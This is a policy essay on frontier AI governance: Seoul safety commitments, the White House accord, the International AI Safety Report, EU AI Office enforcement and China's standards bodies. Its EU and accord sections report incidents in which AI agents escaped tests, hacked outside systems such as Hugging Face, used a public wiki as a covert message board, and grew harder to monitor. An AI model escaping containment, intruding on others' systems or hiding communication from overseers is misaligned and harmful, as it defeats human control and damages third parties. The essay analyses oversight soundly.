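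A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. The model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure takes little computation, needs no human graders, and changes gradually as models improve, which makes it attractive for setting limits.

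Four days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but raised three objections. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and getting rewards for success. This training can make a model much better at hacking or chemistry without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could stay below the limit by limiting the first stage of training and making up the difference later.

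The calculation also involves choices. Suppose two models give the same passage the same total probability, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 50. If the first model has a perplexity of 4, the second has a perplexity of 16, although neither predicts the passage better. Measuring per character instead of per token solves this problem. Agreeing on which passage to use is harder. In the record it published in November, OpenAI tested its models on its own code. Outsiders can't use that code to check the figures, and a rival's models might look weaker on it than they are if they were trained for other work.

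It is unclear which company the proposal would help. A limit on perplexity would most restrict developers whose progress comes from the first stage of training, where OpenAI had just reported rapid progress. Anthropic has an interest in avoiding a measure chosen by its main competitor. Officials can still learn from the dispute, because each company knows enough to find the flaws in the other's measure and has a reason to point them out. Officials would not have had this help if all the developers had agreed on perplexity before approaching the government.

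## Summit pledges, the White House accord and the International AI Safety Report

Officials can use tests to learn what a model can do, but someone still has to decide how much danger is acceptable. Governments have mostly left that decision to developers and asked them for public promises about how they will make it.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given the British institute this access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the government replied that the agreements just reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

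At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the summit's main agreement with industry. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, along with Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu of China. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the pledges but told reporters they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Tech Monitor.

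The companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The fourth summit was in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The second edition of Bengio's report came out just before that summit.

### The Seoul commitments clause by clause

The full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered clauses. Each contains a promise and leaves the company some judgement about how to keep it.

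| Clause | What the companies promised | What each company decides |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release | Whether to assess it before and during training too, and which outside tests to consider |
| II | To set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to check whether a model has crossed them | Where the thresholds lie, and how much say governments have |
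| III | To explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | Which safeguards to use |
| IV | To set out what happens when a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not to develop or release it | Whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead |
| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all this | How much to invest |
| VI | To assign internal responsibilities and enough resources | How much is enough |
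| VII | To tell the public how it is carrying out the first six clauses, and to share further details with trusted bodies such as its home government | What is too sensitive to publish, and what to share privately |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders, "if at all", help assess its risks and its framework | Whether outsiders take part |

Clause II matters most because it lets each company define intolerable risk, and that definition determines which models the company has promised to hold back under clause IV. The company must explain how it chose its thresholds and give examples, but governments contribute only "as appropriate", a phrase that appears four times in the text. A company may also change its approach if it publishes its reasons.

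At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government. Clause II says a company's thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that its home government has joined. Governments could therefore have set the limit themselves, but they would have had to agree on one first.

The commitments apply only to frontier models, which the text defines as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because some other OpenAI models performed better. This argument fits the definition, but it means a company can exempt a powerful model by pointing to a stronger one.

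Britain co-hosted the summit, but the wording of the commitments did little for its own testers. Clause I mentions evaluations by a company's home government, meaning that of the country where it has its headquarters, and by other bodies that governments consider appropriate. Nine of the sixteen signatories have their headquarters in the United States and none in Britain. Anthropic may have disappointed the British government when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in 2026, but it did not clearly break the Seoul commitments.

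### The published frameworks

By December 2025, ten months after the Paris deadline, twelve companies had published safety policies of the kind the pledge required, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten were among the sixteen original signatories, and the other two were Magic and Nvidia. The six original signatories missing from METR's list were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

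METR also recorded what each policy contained. Comparing its results with the list of signatories shows how many of the sixteen had put the central promises in writing:

| Element | Original signatories whose policy included it |
|---|---|
| Any published policy | 10 of 16 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 8 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 6 |
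| All three | 6 (Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI) |

The six include most of the companies with the best models, so the result is better than it looks. But METR recorded only whether a policy mentioned an element, not whether the company followed it. METR also came up with the idea of such policies in 2023, so it is not a neutral judge of their value.

The companies defined intolerable risk differently, even for the same danger. A model meets OpenAI's "high" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google compares the expected harm with the harm expected in a world without generative AI. Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a rival's model already gave the same help, Meta could conclude that its own model enabled nothing unique. OpenAI could not make that argument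 because its baseline is fixed at 2021. Each company therefore chooses for itself whether to use the kind of shifting baseline that weakened NIST's misuse guidelines.

Officials still learn from these policies which dangers a company takes seriously, and they can hold the company to the thresholds it writes down. California's Senate Bill 53 goes further by requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, which makes it riskier for them to break their commitments. The framework must describe how the developer sets its thresholds, but in the part of the law that METR quotes, the developer still chooses them, so it is free to make modest commitments.

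### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said the model beat rival systems on industry benchmarks. Google did not publish a safety report with it. In 2023, the company had promised the White House that it would publish reports on all major releases more powerful than the best existing models, according to Fortune (2025).

Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that the release was "experimental", and that the company had already run safety tests and would publish a model card later. But TIME reported that Google had by then offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Google published the first model card 22 days after the release, with a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added a 17-page document detailing specific tests. The document reported significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including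 hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed by 60 members of the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust". It asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, set a timetable for future safety reports, and say for every release which governments and outside groups had tested the model and when.

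Google replied that it was fulfilling its Seoul commitments. It said that UK AISI and other outside testers, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had checked its models, among them Gemini 2.5. But it told TIME that it had given Gemini 2.5 to UK AISI only after releasing it.

The letter's strongest argument concerned clause VIII. Google had promised to explain how outsiders took part, but for five months it did not tell the public that UK AISI had tested the model. The argument on clause I is weaker, because that clause required Google to assess risks before release, which it says it did, but did not require it to involve a government at that stage. The text also sets no deadline for a report and does not define deployment, so Google could publish late by any ordinary standard and still claim to have met its commitments.

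Other signatories were also slow to publish safety reports. When the letter appeared, xAI had not published one for Grok 4, which it had released in July. OpenAI took 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first model card. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, said the group had focused on Google because DeepMind's headquarters are in London.

The dispute also shows how a pledge can take the place of a law. During the 2024 election campaign Peter Kyle, later the minister responsible for AI, said he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for AI regulation to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach. Parliamentarians who wanted to know who had tested Gemini could therefore only write to the company.

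### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a short voluntary agreement at the White House. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It followed a series of incidents in which models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

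1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on the findings.

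The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the accord also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said the company leaders had drafted the accord's principles themselves (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". He was considering a committee of about ten people to watch over the effort, and planned to consult the industry before naming an official to oversee it. The accord states no means for the government to monitor whether the companies comply.

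The layers could still do some good inside a company. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that hears directly from the safety team would make such warnings harder to ignore. But officials might still not learn of the problem, even though the directors would. The accord is weaker in this respect than the Seoul commitments, because under clause VII companies were at least supposed to share details with their home governments.

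The accord also contains no equivalent of the Seoul thresholds. Its four layers check whether a company's controls work as intended, so a company could pass every check with controls designed to meet too low a standard. Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that developers can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The external auditor is only a partial safeguard, since the accord does not define independence, as Desai (2026) pointed out in *Schellman CEO* on behalf of a firm that sells such audits.

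The regular meetings may matter more than the layers. Developers can warn one another about faults that no outsider has seen, and rivals are good at spotting weak points in each other's methods. But they have less reason to object to a standard that all six can easily meet. If Congress later turns the accord into law, it will probably start from whatever standards these meetings produced, so the companies will have shaped the law before any official drafts it.

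Political donations raise the question of whether the accord was a case of regulatory capture. In 2025, people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife gave the committee $25 million, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Officials accepted the industry's own terms at a time when the public wanted more, with 73% of respondents to a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

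But the administration already opposed new AI rules, so it might have signed a similar text without the donations. Anthropic had spent much of the year in conflict with the White House but got the same terms as OpenAI, which suggests that the terms were not a reward for particular donors. The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

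### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a regular scientific report on advanced AI, which draws on the companies' knowledge but requires no commitments from them. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how developers manage those risks. It makes no policy recommendations.

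Its contributor list names 33 writers besides Bengio. They work for universities, research institutes and think tanks, or independently, and none lists a frontier developer as an employer. There are some indirect ties to the industry. One writer, for example, works for Apollo Research, which depends on developers for access to their unreleased models. The list gives current affiliations but no past jobs, shareholdings or research grants.

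Two groups advise the writers. One is a panel with a member from each of 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's summary of the work, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The United States, home to most of the leading developers, is not among the countries listed. The other group is made up of 24 senior advisers, mostly academics. UK AISI and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat.

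Eighteen companies reviewed the draft report, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine of the eighteen had signed the Seoul commitments. About thirty organisations listed as civil society also reviewed it, including NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. Five of these organisations also employed people who wrote parts of the report.

Specialists comment on early drafts. The writers then combine the chapters and send the result to the panel, the senior advisers, the companies and the civil society groups. The writers consider the comments and incorporate them "where appropriate", and keep "full discretion" over the content. A company can therefore point out an error, supply a missing result or argue that a passage exaggerates a danger, but it cannot veto any of the text.

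The report does not reproduce the companies' comments or the writers' replies, so readers don't know how much the companies changed. Its account of contributors and process does not set out any conflict-of-interest rules. The report lists about 70 informal reviewers by name only. They include James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, but a reader who doesn't recognise his name can't tell that he works for a developer. Publishing the reviewers' employers and the comments would take little effort, and would show whether the companies' suggestions mostly corrected facts or softened conclusions.

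Companies may influence the International AI Safety Report more through the evidence they provide than through their comments. The report relies partly on analyses by AI companies for its finding that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. It also says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Only the developers could know exactly why they did this. Independent writers can judge such evidence sceptically, but they cannot cite tests that companies have not disclosed.

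The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as well as risks from the most capable models, while the 2026 edition concentrates on those risks. Bengio wrote that the team narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, both because careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest and because a narrower report would complement the work of a new UN panel. These are good reasons, and there is no public evidence that companies asked for the change. Still, the change removed several subjects on which developers face lawsuits and regulation, and without a record of the consultation, outsiders can't tell who wanted it.

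### Supplying evidence and writing one's own obligation

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in both the pledges and the report, but they have much more control over how the pledges are applied than over what the report says. If OpenAI thinks the report overstates the danger of biological weapons, it must persuade the report's writers, who also hear from its rivals and critics and can reject its argument. Under the Seoul commitments, OpenAI decides what level of biological risk is intolerable and whether its model has reached that level.

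In terms of Crawford and Sobel's model, the report's writers listen to the expert and then decide, while the pledges let the expert decide without any limit. Delegation can work when a developer wants nearly the same thing as the public. But when the decision is whether to hold back a finished model that could earn billions, their interests may differ so much that officials would do better to set a rough limit themselves.

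However, the report's writers can say what they like partly because nobody has to act on the report. A pledge at least concerns what a company will do, and the company may find it awkward to break a pledge it made publicly.

Britain is now trying to add outside checks to such promises. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" between nations, covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Someone other than the developer would then judge whether its safeguards work, which the Seoul text left optional. The checks would make governments less dependent on developers only if the checkers had access to the companies' own test records and a duty to report to officials. If they reported only to a company's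 directors, as the auditors do under the White House accord, governments would still have to rely on the company's account of the findings.

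## Self-assessment under the EU AI Office

In the European Union, developers have a legal duty to report on their own safety work, and the European Commission can fine them for giving false information. The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers (which it calls "providers") of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means frontier models. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Even so, the provider makes the first judgement on almost every safety question, and that judgement stands unless officials challenge it.

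### From classification to penalty

The provider first decides whether its model belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Act presumes that it does if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Outsiders can estimate the number of operations, but the provider holds the records. A provider above the threshold may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can reject the argument, and it can also classify a model on its own initiative.

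The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act does not prescribe the methods. Most leading Western developers follow the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary text published on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, which involves less paperwork than other ways of proving compliance.

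The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a framework with its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as companies do under the Seoul commitments. Before a release, it tests the model, compares the results with those criteria and decides whether to go ahead. It sets out its evidence and reasoning in a safety report, which the AI Office must receive by the day of release. A company that sends an interim report by then has up to 15 more working days to send the full one. The Office does not have to approve either report, so people may be using a model before any official has read why its developer considers it safe.

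| Question | What the provider decides | How officials can challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model pose systemic risk? | Whether it has crossed the computing threshold, and whether to claim an exception | Reject the claim or classify the model themselves |
| How much risk is acceptable? | Its own criteria and safety margins | Ask for the reasoning and order stronger safeguards |
| What can the model do? | Which tests to run, and who runs them | Demand the records or test the model |
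| Is it ready for release? | Whether and when to release it | Restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| Was an incident serious? | Whether and when to report it | Ask for details and fine a provider that failed to report it |

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's three main powers as a sequence. The Office can first demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Finally, it can order the provider to meet its obligations, reduce a risk or take the model off the European market. Before using the second or third power, officials may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers during that dialogue to fix a problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

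The largest fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for refusing to hand over information or a model, but Article 101 of the Act sets the same 3% limit for those offences and for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. In the cheap-talk model of advice, an expert can exaggerate without penalty. A fine makes exaggeration costly, provided the Office can find out that an answer was false.

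Its right to inspect models could help with that. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, lets officials demand what amounts to full white-box access to a model, including its source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the computers that host it. They can examine and change the model's internal state while it runs, and can ask for at least as much access as the provider's own staff have.

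Under the same regulation, the Commission can tell the provider to switch off any logging that would reveal the tests to the provider. In urgent cases, it can also keep a model off the market based on preliminary evidence of a violation, although much of that evidence would have to come from the provider.

Officials also have ways to learn what a company leaves out of its reports. The Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build products on a provider's model. An engineer who knows that a safety report omits a bad result can tell the Office, which might otherwise have no reason to ask about it.

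### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

The code requires signatories to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. A company may skip outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. It may also skip it if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

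There are sensible reasons for both exceptions. Few organisations can test a frontier model for weapons knowledge, and repeating every test after a minor update would waste their time. But the provider decides whether a new model is similar enough to the old one, and whether the people who answered its call for testers were qualified. A company in a hurry could decide either question in its own favour, and the Office would normally learn of the decision from the safety report, when the model was already on sale.

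Under its own independence rules, the Commission must consider whether the experts it appoints to evaluate a model share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they had a contract with any provider during at least the previous 12 months. The experts also file a declaration of interests. A provider can object to an expert by giving reasons, but it cannot veto the choice. A past contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. Banning everyone who has had one would rule out many of the private evaluators that know frontier models best, because they get access to those models mainly from developers.

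### How the code was written

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical ways to reduce risk. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could attend meetings and comment on three drafts, which appeared between November 2024 and March 2025.

Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The Commission announced the workshops in its original July 2024 call for participants, explaining that the code was mainly addressed to providers. It promised to be transparent about the discussions, for example by sharing minutes with the other participants.

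Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, criticized the process in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), a report based on interviews and lobbying papers. They reported that providers could discuss the text directly with its writers, while most other participants sat in large online meetings where they typed questions into a polling app and voted on which ones should be answered. The two groups concluded that big technology companies had structural advantages and used them to weaken the code.

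They also objected that the Commission had hired consultancies with business interests in AI to help run the process. A conflict of interest at a consultancy is less serious than one among the chairs, because the chairs wrote the text. But anyone who sorts and summarises comments from 1,000 participants has some influence over which ones the chairs notice.

The evidence of unequal access is strong, since the Commission set up the separate workshops itself and said so. It had a fair reason for them, because only a provider can tell the chairs whether its engineers could carry out a proposed test in the time allowed. The successive drafts offer some evidence on whether the access changed the rules.

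The most disputed change made it optional to assess large-scale discrimination. The early drafts had required every signatory to assess it as a systemic risk. The third draft moved it to a list of additional risks that companies could consider, and left four compulsory risks, which were cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The final code kept the four compulsory risks, but signatories also had to consider threats to fundamental rights when looking for others.

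The change reduced the providers' work, which fits the lobbying groups' account. But the chairs could also have made it for legal reasons, without any pressure from companies. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and large-scale discrimination may not meet that definition because much weaker models can cause it too. The drafts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The partial reversal in the final text suggests that the protests also had some effect.

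Google had publicly criticised compulsory third-party testing as going beyond the Act, but the final code kept the requirement, with its two exceptions. Special access therefore did not give providers a veto, though it may have helped them win smaller changes that few outsiders would notice, such as to the definition of a similar model.

Signatories now meet regularly with the AI Office in a Signatory Taskforce, which they set up to help apply the code consistently. The Office chairs the taskforce, and the European Commission publishes its rules and list of members. Bodies like this often decide what a vague clause means in practice, and critics of the industry have no seat on the taskforce unless they have signed the code as providers.

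The Commission's list has 21 signatories of the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, and neither did any of the leading Chinese developers. All of these companies must still obey the Act if they offer their models in Europe. According to Christoph, the Commission promises in its guidelines to place more trust in signatories, while other providers can expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information. This encourages companies to sign, but it could also mean fewer questions for the companies that build most of the best models.

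### Staff and scientific advice

Before enforcement began, the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI Safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer quoted in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The remaining 100 or so include people who promote European AI or fund research, so the total is a poor measure of the Office's ability to check a frontier model.

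*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the staff who evaluate models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together employed 71 people. That leaves roughly 30 for compliance, which covers much more than frontier models.

McNeil reported at the end of July that the Commission was adding 38 people to the Office. Politis reported that the Commission expected about 40 additional positions in the same two units to become available during 2027. These are probably the same jobs, and if so, most of the new staff had not yet arrived when enforcement began. The campaign group Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

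Pay is one obstacle to hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that in 2025 the Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, which narrows the gap with UK AISI's higher salaries but not the gap with AI developers' salaries. The Commission's rules and habits are also obstacles. Recruits must be EU citizens, whereas UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for many of its technical jobs. Officials also face informal pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. At least two of the Office's staff left for UK AISI in 2025.

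Hiring at the Office can be slow. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, until late July 2026, just before enforcement began. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes his academic career in the safety and control of AI-enabled systems and mentions no job at a frontier developer. Abate therefore has fewer obvious ties to the companies than several leaders of UK AISI, but also less inside knowledge of how those companies work. The Office has recruited some people with such knowledge, including Simon Möller, who came to the safety unit from Google.

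A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts also advises the Office and national authorities. It first met shortly before enforcement began. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is its chair and Nicolas Moës its vice-chair, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The panel can formally warn the Office about a systemic risk, which gives the Office grounds to evaluate a model. The Commission can also appoint panel members directly as evaluators, without the public call it normally needs for other experts, which could save weeks in an emergency. But an advisory panel can't replace full-time testers who run experiments on every major release.

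The Commission plans to use contractors for that work. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with evaluating systemic risks. In July 2026 Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced another call to increase the EU's testing capacity, especially for cybersecurity. She hoped to have the new capacity working by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). The cybersecurity agency ENISA is providing some help in the meantime, and by 10 September it was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as well as Mythos 5, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

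### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information to several providers. Virkkunen confirmed this in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The safety questions covered how companies stop a person or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. A company that ignores the first request can get a second, and risks a fine if it doesn't answer that either.

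Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that a Commission spokesman said more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Euractiv reported that the questions to more than 30 companies concerned copyright, and Virkkunen did not name the companies that got safety questions, so the figure does not show that officials questioned 30 frontier developers about safety. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. He described the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

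Virkkunen said that some providers received none of the requests because officials had already been in close contact with them for months. Cornelißen, citing the news agency Agence Europe, reported that the requests went mainly to companies outside these informal talks. The Commission would not say at the time whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

Informal talks help a small office because they are quicker than legal correspondence, and an engineer may be franker when lawyers have not prepared every answer. But the fines for misleading information apply to answers to formal requests. A company on good terms with officials might therefore answer questions informally that another company would be asked formally, and so take less legal risk. The companies with the best access to the Office tend to be the ones whose models matter most, so the threat of a penalty is most important for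 their answers.

### The hacking incidents

Incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic soon tested this informal approach. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 5 September OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board.

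OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report about the wiki, but the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when it had arrived. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before they publicly confirmed it. Outsiders can't tell whether the company reported on time without knowing when the report arrived and how the Office classified the incident.

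On 11 September Regnier warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. In October Virkkunen disclosed that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

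These requests are the best evidence so far that the Office does not simply accept what the leading developers tell it. It had been in close contact with both companies and still judged their accounts inadequate. But both incidents were already public and embarrassing, so the Office needed no special expertise to see that something had gone wrong. Finding a fault in a safety report that nobody outside the company had questioned would be a harder test of its independence.

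The Office may also have trouble proving that the law covers the incidents. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether the Act applies to a model that escapes from a testing environment, and Constantin (2026) reported in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers dispute its scope. The difficulty arises because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A provider could argue that this exclusion covers an agent in a closed test, even if the agent escapes and attacks someone else's computers.

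The Commission has a reasonable answer, at least for a model that the company later sells. Under its guidelines, a model's life begins with the main training run, and the provider must manage systemic risks throughout that life, so a problem in testing is evidence about the risks of the released product. This argument is weaker for an experimental model that never reaches the market, although such a model can do just as much damage if it escapes. If the companies' lawyers win on this point, the Office will depend on voluntary disclosure for some of developers' most dangerous systems.

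By late November, the Office had done no more in public than ask questions. In early October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) recorded complaints about the pace and resources of enforcement. In November, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA urged European leaders to use the Office's full powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They pointed out in their letter that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including those about the computing power used in training and the results of safety tests.

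The two kinds of check would need different skills. To verify a computing figure, officials would have to compare it with records of the chips the provider used and how long they ran. To verify a test result, they would need the original model, the same tools and settings, and enough time to repeat the experiment. With about 40 safety staff, the Office could check only a small share of the claims it receives. It could choose them at random, which the law already allows for documents. Before fully evaluating a model, however, it must show that the information it has is insufficient or that there is a systemic risk to investigate.

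## Industry bodies in China's AI safety standards

The Chinese government has more power over developers than any of the governments described so far. A company that offers a chatbot or an image generator to the Chinese public must register it with the state. *AI Safety in China*, a review of 2024 by the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, compares the process to licensing and counts 302 registered systems by the end of that year. Yet developers help write the tests that registration relies on, and they sign safety pledges that state institutions organise.

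### Company bodies, state bodies and mixtures

Two government bodies matter most here. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and oversees registration. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the AI industry and has its own safety researchers.

| Body | Kind | Ties to the state | Role of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance | Both an industry and a state body | The industry ministry guides it, and a state academy runs its secretariat | Join as members and sign its pledges |
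| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | State research academy | Belongs to the industry ministry | Register their products for its tests |
| TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | State body that uses company drafters | Works under the national standards administration and closely with the internet regulator | Help draft standards |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed research laboratory | Depends on government backing | Work alongside it in drafting groups |
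| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Network of state institutes and universities | Has the government's support | Sign its version of the Alliance's pledges |

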